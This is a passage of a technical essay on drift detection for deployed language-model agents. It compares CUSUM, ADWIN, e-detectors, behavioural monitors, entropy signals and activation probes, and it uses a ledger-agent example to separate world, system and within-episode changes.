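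| Detector | What the user sets | Rough delay when success falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Both success rates and a threshold (here 6.9) | 45 steps |
| DDM | Number of standard deviations (here 3) | 100 steps |
| ADWIN | δ (here 0.05) | 170 steps |

The comparison is a reasonable guide to how much worse detection gets when the type of change isn't known in advance. It isn't quite fair, though, because these settings produce false alarms at different rates and CUSUM is given the exact size of the change.

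A detector also needs data of a suitable type and scale. In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) monitored the errors of a program that forecasts cloud server load. They made the load change in four ways, in streams of 301 steps. ADWIN and DDM raised no alarms, and Page-Hinkley raised one. DDM is designed for right-or-wrong outcomes and ADWIN for values between 0 and 1, whereas the forecast errors were continuous and averaged about 0.17.

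The researchers' own detector compared the average of the latest errors with the average on earlier validation data, and it triggered 42 times. Its threshold is so low that even a stable stream would often cross it by chance. This suited their purpose because each trigger led only to a small model update, but the detector would be useless for deciding when to alert an engineer.

### Detectors that need correct answers and detectors that don't

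DDM and the CUSUM detector in the example above both require a record of whether each output was right. For the ledger agent, that means someone has to check its postings, and only checked postings count toward the detection delay. If the company audits one invoice in ten, a delay of 45 observations lasts 450 invoices, or more than a month.

CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN can also monitor numbers that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, such as the share of invoices that are foreign or the share that the agent forwards to a manager. Cerqueira and colleagues list the distributions of inputs and of predictions among the signals that people use when labels arrive late. People who use these signals assume that a change in them indicates a likely change in performance.

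That assumption can fail in two ways. A new mix of invoices may do no harm, while a lower approval limit causes errors that such signals don't reveal. Output monitors can also miss errors when an agent makes more arithmetic mistakes but forwards the same share of invoices in the same confident tone.

Xie suggests other scores for language models, including user corrections, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and the consistency of retrieved documents. Corrections are easier to collect than labels and can partly replace them, but their frequency also changes when users become more careful or more trusting.

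Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 drift detectors on seven real data sets, into which they introduced sudden and gradual changes at known points. Three less famous detectors, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, performed best overall. Tuning each detector on the other data sets before testing it also gave substantially better results than using the default settings. However, the researchers first shuffled every data set to remove any changes it already contained. Shuffling also removes most of the dependence between neighbouring observations, which is one of the main difficulties in real streams.

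### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM needs the probability of each observation under both the pre-change and post-change distributions, which nobody can write down for clinical notes or customer emails. A newer family of methods, *e-detectors*, uses bets instead of these probabilities.

The CUSUM example can be read as a gambler starting with one euro and betting that the agent has got worse. Each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. If the agent is still right 90% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If the agent has got worse, the wealth tends to grow. The threshold of 6.9 corresponds to a wealth of 1,000 euros, since ln(1,000) = 6.9.

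Because the time of the change is unknown, an e-detector starts a new one-euro bet at every step and keeps reinvesting the wealth from earlier bets. One version raises an alarm when the combined wealth M of all these bets reaches a threshold B. If nothing has changed, the expected wealth at the time of the alarm can't exceed the expected amount staked, which is one euro per step. Since the wealth at an alarm is at least B, the average number of steps before a false alarm is also at least B. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

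Shin and colleagues, who introduced e-detectors, tested one on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They assumed only that no game ended with a margin above 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement was −1 or worse. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) extends the idea to text and images, where even the quantity to monitor is unclear. Before each new observation Xₜ, the method uses the earlier observations to guess when a change may have happened and trains a classifier, f, to tell the data before that point from the data after it. The next bet is about f, which should give high scores to observations from after the change and low scores to earlier ones.

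A fair bet requires knowing what score f would give on average if nothing had changed. The researchers estimate this from a *calibration set* of m observations Z₁ to Zₘ, collected before monitoring begins. The return on the bet is

rₜ = f(Xₜ) − (1/m) · Σᵢ f(Zᵢ)

and the combined wealth is

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) · (1 + λ·rₜ)

Here λ is the fraction of the wealth at stake, which they set to 0.5, and t counts observations. For example, if a new clinical note scores 0.8 and the calibration notes average 0.5, the return is 0.3 and the wealth grows by 15%, on top of the new stake. If every note after a change scored 0.8, the wealth would go from zero to 1,000 in 35 notes.

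The classifier may change at every step, as long as it is fixed before the next observation arrives and is never trained on the calibration set. If it were trained on that set, the gambler could bet on the set's quirks and profit even when nothing had changed.

Because the calibration average is an estimate, the guarantee is weaker than for an exact e-detector. The researchers proved that the average run length is at least B in the limit as the calibration set grows. In simulations, 30 calibration observations were enough to meet every target run length they tried. With 10, the average run length fell below the target when the target was 10,000.

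Their most realistic test used notes from an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes for doctors, in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the scribe's model on February 25, 2026, and disclosed little beyond the date. Each observation recorded how a clinician had edited a draft, with 300 observations from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after.

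All the adaptive methods detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure of change. The fastest were a classifier trained on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text) and an ensemble that combined this classifier with a language model's guesses. The language model alone was slower but produced readable explanations in the form of yes-or-no questions whose answers had changed. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%.

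The alarm in this case marked an improvement. Many of the rheumatologists reported that the new notes were better structured and needed less cutting. An e-detector of this kind only detects differences, so someone still has to judge whether they are harmful.

The test was also easier than live monitoring. The researchers built each stream by drawing notes at random from the periods before and after the update, so the notes weren't in the order doctors wrote them. They checked the false alarm rate on restaurant reviews and bird photographs but not on the clinical notes.

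### What the detectors assume

These methods share four assumptions, though some depend on them more than others.

The baseline has to be stable and accurately estimated. Suppose a company checks 100 requests, finds 90 successes and sets up the CUSUM detector from the example. The standard error of that estimate is three percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 84%. The average run length would then fall from roughly 14,000 to around 500, even though the success rate had not changed. Weekly cycles cause similar trouble if harder requests arrive at weekends.

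The observations should be independent, or nearly so. At a 10% failure rate, seven independent failures in a row have a probability of one in ten million, and are enough to take CUSUM from zero past 6.9. But if a supplier sends a batch of seven unreadable invoices, all seven may fail for the same reason. Shin and colleagues' guarantee holds under some kinds of dependence. In the example, it holds as long as the chance of failure, given everything so far, never exceeds 10% before the change. A batch of bad invoices breaks that condition, because after the first failure the next one is much more likely.

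These detectors need a long stream. The method that Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues used on the clinical notes needed 30 notes for calibration and then processed another 75 before it began to bet. ADWIN needs hundreds of observations to detect a moderate change.

The change also has to last for CUSUM to raise an alarm. If success falls to 0.7 for only 20 steps, CUSUM's score rises by about 3 points on average, less than half of what an alarm requires, and falls back over about the next 26 steps. This is useful when the aim is to ignore brief disturbances, but a short, serious failure can also pass without an alarm.

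A stream of separate requests to a deployed model can come close to meeting all four. For example, a service might read one invoice per request, each time in a new context. It handles 2,000 invoices a day, and clerks check a random 100 of them. Over several weeks, the clerks find that the service gets 90% right. One request's output doesn't enter the next request's context, and random sampling makes it less likely that the clerks check many invoices from the same batch. If the vendor then installs a model that gets only 70% right, the drop lasts until someone fixes it.

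CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 would detect that drop after about 45 checked invoices, or half a day. The guarantee allows a false alarm every 10 days on average, but if the assumptions hold, the true average is closer to 140 days. The monitor is useful and needs very little computation, and most of the effort is the clerks' time.

These detectors are less suited to the steps of a single agent run. Xie points out that observations depend on one another when replies, tool results and feedback shape later prompts, and suggests looking for changes in the distribution of each new score *given the history so far*. That requires a model of how a healthy run develops, which is much harder to obtain than a single success rate.

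## Can drift detectors work inside a single episode?

A company that runs one ledger agent for a month at a time would want an alarm during the month, while a reset can still prevent mistakes. The detector would have to monitor the agent's own steps, which violate most of the assumptions that make CUSUM or ADWIN dependable.

Şenol ran the most direct test, on the 100-turn dialogues in which accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. Each reply had up to six scores, including whether it was correct and how closely repeated replies to the same prompt agreed. Şenol averaged each score over the latest 20 turns and passed the averages to five detectors: CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, DDM, ADWIN and EWMA, which tracks an average weighted toward recent values. Şenol used the dialogues whose questions stayed at one difficulty as examples of normal behaviour, and chose the most sensitive threshold that raised an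 alarm in at most 5% of them.

In the other dialogues, a detector succeeded if it raised an alarm within 33 turns of a scheduled change in difficulty. To count as an early warning, the alarm also had to come before the accuracy-based alarm, and the method had to work across models. No combination of score and detector met all three conditions.

### The decline starts before the baseline

These dialogues had no healthy stretch that a detector could use as its reference period. For GPT-4o-mini, a detector that used the first 20 turns would treat 34% accuracy as normal, and one that used the first 30 would treat 26% as normal. Using only the first five would avoid most of the decline, but an accuracy estimate from five answers has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

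Şenol took the thresholds from other dialogues, but the model's performance collapsed in those too, even though their questions stayed equally hard. With the full history in the context, no threshold on accuracy met the 5% target in most configurations, because the supposedly normal dialogues kept setting off alarms. These alarms were right in a sense, since the model really was failing. The other scores detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes in time.

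In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in simulations that fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while adaptive baselines, which move with the data, miss agents that change slowly enough.

To get a healthy start, Şenol also monitored the dialogues with an exact state summary, in which accuracy stayed high except where the questions got harder. Şenol tuned rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models:

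| Rule | Model | Scheduled changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy | Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 dialogues | – |
| CUSUM on accuracy | Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | – |
| Threshold on logical coherence | Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 dialogues |
| Threshold on logical coherence | Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The design of the monitor partly explains these results. It averaged scores over a 20-turn window and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. In a later audit, Şenol removed the window and ran CUSUM on individual scores, with turns 1 to 30 as the reference period. CUSUM on accuracy detected the change in 13 to 15 of the 18 dialogues for each model. Its threshold, again set on GPT-4o-mini, caused no false alarms on that model but three in 12 dialogues with Llama-3 70B.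 CUSUM on coherence, which can be scored without knowing the correct answers, detected the change in only five to eight dialogues, and its alarms usually came later.

A detector can catch a good share of changes within one dialogue if the dialogue starts well and someone checks every answer. The first condition fails when an agent declines from the first turn, and the second fails in ordinary use.

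ADWIN never raised an alarm in the original tests. Şenol traced this to the implementation, which left the variance term out of ADWIN's threshold, and reran the affected analyses with a corrected version. The conclusions stayed the same. A detector may raise no alarms because the agent is healthy or because the detector is broken. Şenol recommends first showing that a detector can raise an alarm on streams of the intended length.

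### Steps that affect one another

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that most theory about concept drift assumes consecutive observations are independent. They also argue that the usual notion of a stationary process is unsuited to data that depend on one another, as an agent's steps clearly do. Xie adds that *exchangeability*, the weaker assumption that the order of the observations doesn't matter, is hard to justify for an agent's history.

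From the posting error at step 40 onward, for example, every balance the ledger agent states is wrong. The CUSUM detector tuned to detect a fall in success rate from 0.9 to 0.7 would raise an alarm by step 46, after seven failures, even if the agent had subtracted each later invoice correctly. The alarm would be useful to the company, but the agent would not have become less reliable.

Dependence between outcomes also reduces the information in a stream. If neighbouring outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step between them, an average of 20 outcomes is about as precise as an average of seven independent ones.

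Calibrating the detector on shuffled data hides this problem. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes detectors with thresholds calibrated on shuffled versions of two real data sets. When the data arrived in their original order, 68% to 99% of the runs produced false alarms. The excess was due to both dependence and real drift already in the data. Calibrating the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to detect faults.

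A drift detector for an agent also has to have its threshold calibrated on whole episodes, with the steps in their original order. This works only if some of those episodes are free of degradation.

### The smallest drop one dialogue can reveal

Stream learning usually treats a stream as infinitely long, according to *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018), but an episode ends after perhaps 100 or 400 steps. Whether that is enough to identify drift depends on the stream. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that 100 samples suffice in some streams, while 10,000 are too few in others.

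Şenol derived how large a drop has to be before a simple monitor can detect it. The monitor averages the last W outcomes in each of m dialogues, so it has n = m·W outcomes, each either right or wrong. The chance of a right answer is p₀ before the change and p₁ = p₀ − δ afterwards. If the outcomes are independent, their average has a standard deviation of σ₀/√n before the change and σ₁/√n after it, where

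σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁))

The monitor raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold k. To keep the chance of a false alarm at α, the threshold has to be

k = p₀ − z₁₋α · σ₀/√n

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a given probability under a normal distribution, such as 1.645 for 95%. To detect the drop with probability β, the threshold must also lie far enough above the new average:

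k ≥ p₁ + z_β · σ₁/√n

Substituting the first expression for k into the second and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (z₁₋α · σ₀ + z_β · σ₁) / √(m·W)

If an agent is normally right 80% of the time, a monitor that checks its last 20 turns and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise an alarm when at most 13 answers (65%) are right. For the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop, accuracy must fall by about 24 percentage points, to 56%.

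This allows for only one comparison. A monitor that checks after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold. Şenol split the 5% over the 67 turns from turn 34 to turn 100, and also simulated the detectors used in the tests:

| Dialogues pooled | Smallest drop, one comparison | Smallest drop, 67 comparisons | Drop needed in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
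| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The scheduled changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so the original monitor was unlikely to detect them in a single dialogue. Dependence makes detection harder, raising the figure of 0.24 to about 0.4 at the correlation of 0.5 given above. However, the bound applies only to a threshold on an average, and the CUSUM in Şenol's audit did better than expected from the simulated detectors.

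A longer episode doesn't necessarily help if the decline is slow. If the ledger agent's error rate rises steadily from 1% to 5% over 400 invoices, it averages 2% in the first half of the month and 4% in the second, a difference of 2 percentage points. With δ = 0.05, ADWIN would need a difference of about 23 points to detect a change between the two halves. Its formula is conservative by design, but adjusting the settings can't close a gap that large.

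### Scores that stay reassuring while accuracy falls

So far the monitor has known which answers were right. A deployed system usually doesn't, so Şenol also tested scores that don't depend on the correct answer. *Consistency* measures how often several replies to the same prompt reach the same answer, and *stability* measures how similar their wording and reasoning are. *Logical coherence* measures how rarely consecutive steps of the reasoning contradict each other. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with the full history:

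| Score | Start of the dialogue | End of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Logical coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Between turns 6 and 15, consistency between replies rose while accuracy halved. Consistency fell only after most of the accuracy had gone. The model had probably settled on a wrong state and then reasoned from it in much the same way each time. If the ledger agent reasons from a remaining total of €90,000 when the true figure is €106,200, asking it five times may produce the same wrong answer five times.

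A detector could watch for unusually high stability instead. But replies may also become more alike when an agent settles into a routine and handles it well, so a rise in stability doesn't indicate whether the answers are right.

Şenol had complete data on stability and consistency only for GPT-4o-mini in these long dialogues. The shorter arithmetic conversations provide some support from other models. In those conversations, none of the three scores had a detectable link with failure after Şenol controlled for model, turn, information revealed and context length. Şenol also replayed completed conversations from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout with and without the model's earlier replies, and stability was higher when the replies were included.

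### A baseline from other episodes

Dubey (2026) makes a better case for detectors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. Dubey's monitor gets its baseline from other episodes that went well and examines what the agent does as well as what it writes.

At each step, the monitor records a numerical representation of the text, token uncertainty, and details of the action, such as the tool, the delay and any error. A small neural network, trained only on healthy episodes, predicts each step's values from those of earlier steps. The prediction error measures how surprising the step was. A separate CUSUM adds up the surprise for each of the three kinds of data, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest total passes a threshold. Dubey sets the threshold so that about 5% of healthy validation episodes would exceed it at some point.

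This design avoids two of the problems above. It doesn't rely on the start of the run being healthy, and the network predicts each step from the ones before it, much as Xie recommends for dependent data. It doesn't need labels for individual steps, but someone has to know which earlier episodes were healthy.

Dubey collected 2,823 episodes, of which 770 used real tools, and introduced most of the failures deliberately at known steps. Detection rates in nine sets of real-tool episodes varied with the type of failure:

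| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to more | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of the nine sets |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of the five sets that contained it |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

A monitor that can't judge content can still catch loops and repeated tool errors, because they change the agent's actions. It may miss a wrong document, which may leave the sequence of actions unchanged. Adding data about the content of tool results helped detect some of these failures, but a wrong number in a valid format still went undetected.

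The CUSUM monitor did best when a failure had time to develop. Dubey compared it with a monitor that judged each step separately. CUSUM's advantage was 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained after the failure began, 14 points for four to eight steps and 40 points for nine or more. The two monitors also modelled normal behaviour differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CUSUM. But one would expect the advantage to grow this way if adding up evidence helps.

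Many failures leave no such time. Dubey also applied the method to 1,882 runs from another project, where 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the failure. The monitor ranked failed runs above successful ones fairly well, with an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.745, where guessing scores 0.5. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of the failures.

More seriously, every monitor of this type that Dubey tested missed slow goal drift. The monitors succeeded mainly on abrupt, artificial failures, whereas within-episode degradation is often gradual. In 30 high-temperature episodes, they ranked the 11 failures that arose naturally no better than chance. They caught one of three fabricated figures. Even with a baseline from episodes at the same temperature, they raised alarms in 36% of healthy runs.

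The baseline doesn't transfer well between models either. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B and applied to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools, had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised alarms in 75% of healthy episodes. After it was recalibrated on healthy Llama episodes, its AUROC was 0.885. A company would therefore need new healthy episodes to recalibrate the monitor whenever the vendor changed the model, and perhaps also when the temperature or tools changed.

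*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested Dubey's released monitor on many runs by a coding agent. The monitor's AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.55 through the first 30 steps and later rose only to about 0.6. These runs contained natural failures by a much stronger model, so they are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the artificial ones.

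A baseline from other episodes is also limited if every long episode declines, as in Şenol's dialogues, because there are then no healthy long episodes to fit it to. A monitor fitted to typical runs would predict the decline and therefore not flag it. Dubey's experiments don't test this case.

### Checking the work directly

Dubey got better results from ordinary programs that check the agent's work. One recalculates the total the agent reports, using the tool results it received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. On the same episodes at the normal temperature, they compared with the monitor as follows:

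| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in this set, which would make them look better than they are. On 120 new episodes with the checks unchanged, the totals caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. Without adjustment, they also caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 8B, but that set had only ten successful episodes, so it is weak evidence about false alarms.

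The checks work because they don't need an estimate of normal behaviour. For the ledger agent, a program could compare every posted amount with the invoice and recalculate the balance. It would catch the €1,800 invoice posted as €18,000 right at step 40, without needing a reference period or more evidence. Such checks are available only where software can work out part of the right answer. The company can't use a simple formula to check whether the agent wrote a sensible reply to an angry supplier.

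An early alarm also makes repair possible. Dubey took 55 failed episodes and reran each from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Rerunning them without further instruction recovered 16%, which is the effect of a second chance alone. Asking the agent to check its work recovered 36%. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving any of the values, recovered 45%, the only result that remained significant after correction for testing several methods.

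Hints that also included the values recovered only 36%, compared with 45% when they just named the failed check. This difference may be chance, but evidently the agents didn't need the answer, since 26 of the 55 hints with values contained the correct total. Over all 120 episodes, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without making any correct run fail. When a tool was broken, rerunning the step usually returned the same broken result.

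### Token entropy

Token probabilities offer another signal that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is high when many next tokens seem about equally likely. For one token it is

H = −Σᵥ P(v) · ln P(v)

where P(v) is the probability of token v. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. ERGO averages the entropy over each reply and compares it with the previous reply's average. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt and answers it in a new context.

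GPT-4o's average score on tasks that arrived in pieces was 75.6 with ERGO, compared with 51.4 in ordinary conversations. But well-timed resets can't account for all of that gain. GPT-4o triggered about one reset per 51 messages, and a task had about six messages, so roughly one task in nine included a reset. Even if each of those resets turned a complete failure into a complete success, the average score would rise by about 12 points, not 24, unless tasks varied widely around these averages. Khalid and colleagues took the scores for ordinary conversations from the earlier study by Laban and colleagues, so other differences between the two sets of runs may have contributed.

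The comparison of different kinds of reset is better evidence for the entropy signal. With Llama 3.1 8B on a tool-calling task, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones. The entropy method also used the fewest resets. The test had only 50 questions, but it suggests that entropy gives some information about when to reset.

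The thresholds ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o, so each model needs its own. ERGO also compares each reply only with the previous one and keeps no running total, so a slow rise over 50 turns would never trigger it.

Entropy also does not always rise when an agent goes wrong. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports that, in one harness, average entropy fell as the number of tool calls grew, in both successful and failed runs. Under some conditions, wrong runs often had long outputs and low entropy, but in another harness they had higher entropy than correct runs. In Dubey's data, removing the token-uncertainty measurements left the monitor's AUROC unchanged to three decimal places. Şenol did not collect token probabilities, so it is unknown whether entropy would have revealed the collapse in those dialogues.

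### Internal activations

Someone who runs the model can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an episode would fail. With Qwen2.5 7B in a text-based crafting game, the probe's AUC was 0.86 after the first round. With Qwen3 1.7B on a shopping site, the AUC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. Probes did better than classifiers that used only observable behaviour, such as error messages and output length.

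Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop episodes that would probably fail. In the best case, this saved 60% of the generated tokens at a setting designed to let 90% of successful episodes finish. Repeated checks make it hard to control how many successful episodes finish. If two checks each let 98% of them continue, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on whether the checks stop the same episodes. Certifying that at least 99% finish takes about 299 labelled successful episodes, even if the probe stops none of them. After a distribution shift, someone has to collect new labelled episodes and refit the probe and its thresholds.

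A probe that makes a successful prediction in the first round may be recognising that the task is hard. It can't be detecting within-episode degradation, because the agent has hardly begun. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how misleading this can be with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate scores 0.90 over all 20 runs, but it can't distinguish a successful run from a failed one on the same task.

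They therefore compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Probes on the activations of two newer models had average AUROCs of only 0.509 and 0.513 in the early turns. In another data set, a predictor based on observable behaviour improved from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty, so some evidence of failure builds up during a run, though it was easier to find in weaker models. When recorded runs were replayed at two token budgets, stopping a run early helped only if the AUROC for runs of the same task reached about 0.84 or 0.93, depending on the budget.

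Ruan and colleagues tested different models in other environments, so this doesn't directly refute their findings. But they only separated the training tasks from the test tasks, which stops a probe from memorising individual tasks but still lets it recognise hard ones.

In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) target decline more directly by training a probe to recognise loops, wandering and lack of progress. They report an AUROC of 0.840, but from only 35 examples, ten of which showed decline. The labels came from the same model that produced the reasoning. A second attempt yielded three examples of decline, too few to calculate a score. The study therefore shows little more than that such a probe can be built.

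### What carries over from stream learning

Accumulating evidence over many steps still works within a single episode. CUSUM needs a change that lasts, and a decline within an episode usually does last because the material that causes it stays in the context. A long run of surprising steps can therefore justify an alarm even though a few are weak evidence, as the results for Dubey's longer failures suggest.

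A drift detector monitoring a service that handles separate requests can spend a month establishing the normal error rate. An agent may already be declining by its sixth turn, so the detector cannot learn a baseline from the episode itself. The baseline has to come from healthy episodes of the same deployment, from a program that calculates the right answer, or from the same model working without the accumulated history.

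Şenol tried a limited version of the last option, measuring how often the model was ready to answer when it saw only the user's messages but still asked for more information when it also saw its own replies. This measure predicted a final gap in readiness modestly, with an AUROC of 0.627, while the gap at the last turn before the end predicted it better on its own, at 0.672. The measure thus recorded a failure already under way. Comparing the answers themselves might reveal more, but Şenol did not test that.

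Pooling episodes is the other promising change. When Şenol combined six dialogues at the same turn, CUSUM on accuracy detected all three types of scheduled change in both Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. These dialogues had exact state summaries, so they started healthy. Each model had only two combined streams without a change, and one of the four raised a false alarm. Even for the model with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

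Pooling episodes by step number can show that agents of a certain kind tend to fail after step 200, which is enough to decide when to reset them, but it can't show whether this month's ledger agent is failing. It also requires many comparable episodes, and a company with one agent that runs one episode a month would need a year and a half to collect 18.

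## How to tell which kind of change has occurred

An alarm is evidence that an agent's results have changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the ledger agent starts making more mistakes, the company might suspect its suppliers, the approval rule, the vendor's latest model, a wrong note in the agent's memory or the length of the transcript. To find out, someone has to compare two situations that differ in only one of these. This takes time, and new invoices arrive in the meantime. Xie suggests interim measures such as falling back on another system, having people review the output or suspending the affected feature.

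### Four comparisons

A fixed probe tests for a system change by sending the same input each time. The company should compare the new replies with the old ones rather than with an answer key, because a new approval rule changes the key even when the agent stays the same. A direct probe bypasses the harness and memory, so the company should also run a test invoice through the whole agent with its memory loaded.

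Direct probes can be very cheap, but the single-letter probe of Chauvin and colleagues can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware. Because it reads only the first token, it would also miss a setting that cuts replies short at busy times.

To test for a change in the world, the company can keep the system fixed and vary the tasks. It runs a sample of spring invoices and a sample of recent ones on an archived copy of the agent, each in a new context. If the copy does worse on the recent invoices, either the invoices or the rules have changed. Marking the recent invoices by both the old rule and the new one shows how much each contributes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the formula behind this:

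E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The left side is the change in the average error ℓ. Z₀ and Z₁ are the error rates for each kind of input before and after, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new mix of inputs. Suppose the foreign share of invoices rises from 10% to 40% and the approval limit also drops to €2,000, with the error rates used earlier. The archived agent then gets 6.5% of the spring invoices wrong. It gets 11% of the recent ones wrong by the old rule and at least 18.8% by the new rule. The new mix therefore adds 4.5 percentage points and the new rule at least 7.8. (The split depends on the order. Applying the new rule first would attribute 8.7 points to the rule and 3.6 to the mix.)

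This test requires an archive of the weights, harness, instructions and memory, which many companies don't have. A customer can't store the weights of a closed model, and the vendor may withdraw the old version. Renting an open-weight model doesn't guarantee stability either, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found were at endpoints serving open-weight models. To have a dependable archive, a company has to keep the weights and run them itself. Even then, it may be unable to repeat tasks that used a website or tool that no longer exists.

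To test for within-episode degradation, the company can ask the same question on the same day with and without the accumulated history. Şenol defines three contexts that make this precise. If u stands for the user's messages, y for the model's replies and s for the exact state of the task, the model receives one of these at turn k:

- Full history: u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …, yₖ₋₁, uₖ
- Messages only: u₁, u₂, …, uₖ
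- State summary: sₖ₋₁, uₖ

With the full history, the ledger agent sees every balance it has stated, right or wrong. With the messages only, it has to work out the balance from the invoices. With the summary, it needs only the current balance and the latest invoice. If it does better with the messages only than with the full history, its own replies are probably hurting its performance, though removing them also shortens the context. If it does better still with the summary, the remaining difficulty comes from processing so many invoices.

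A company can run this test on a modest number of questions. In Şenol's shorter experiment, 48 paired tasks were enough to establish a loss of 21 percentage points but not one of 10. The copies must not be able to post invoices or send messages, so someone has to disconnect the tools or replay recorded results. The context without history also has to include every fact the question depends on. Otherwise, the copy without history may fail for lack of information, making the history look harmless.

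The company can also use its ordinary logs to compare the same step positions on different dates, such as the first 50 steps of episodes in spring and in autumn. This requires no extra runs, but someone has to check enough invoices at each position. If 80 of 100 late steps are correct, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be chance. The comparison can't distinguish a change in the world from a change in the system, since either could have happened between the two dates.

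| Cause | Fixed probe, now and earlier | Recent and older tasks on an archived copy | Late question with and without history | Same step position on different dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New invoices or a new rule | Same replies | Worse on recent tasks | No difference | Worse, even at step 1 |
| New weights or serving software | Different replies | No difference | Usually no difference | Usually worse, even at step 1 |
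| New harness or changed memory | Same if sent directly to the model, often different through the whole agent | No difference | Depends on the fault | Worse where the fault applies |
| Within-episode degradation alone | Same replies | No difference | Worse with history | No change, but late steps are worse than early ones |

Several causes can be present at once. For example, if an agent starts using a new model that handles long transcripts badly, its replies to the probe will change, it will do worse with the history than without it, and its performance may drop from one month to the next only at late steps.

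### When users assign longer tasks

An agent's overall accuracy can fall even if its accuracy at every step position stays the same. Suppose that in both spring and autumn it gets 95% of early steps right and 80% of late ones. If users assign longer tasks by autumn and the share of late steps rises from 20% to 60%, overall accuracy falls from 92% to 86%.

| | Accuracy | Share of steps in spring | Share of steps in autumn |
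|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Late steps | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| All steps | | 92% correct | 86% correct |

The pooled figures are 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% and 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%. If "late" means after step 50 and all tasks are equally long, a change in use that doubles task length, from about 62 steps to 125, is enough to produce this drop.

A CUSUM detector tuned to detect a fall from 92% to 86%, with a threshold of 6.9, would raise an alarm after about 340 checked steps. The alarm would be correct, because the distribution of the pooled stream has changed. But an engineer who took it to mean that the model or the invoices had changed would look for a cause that doesn't exist.

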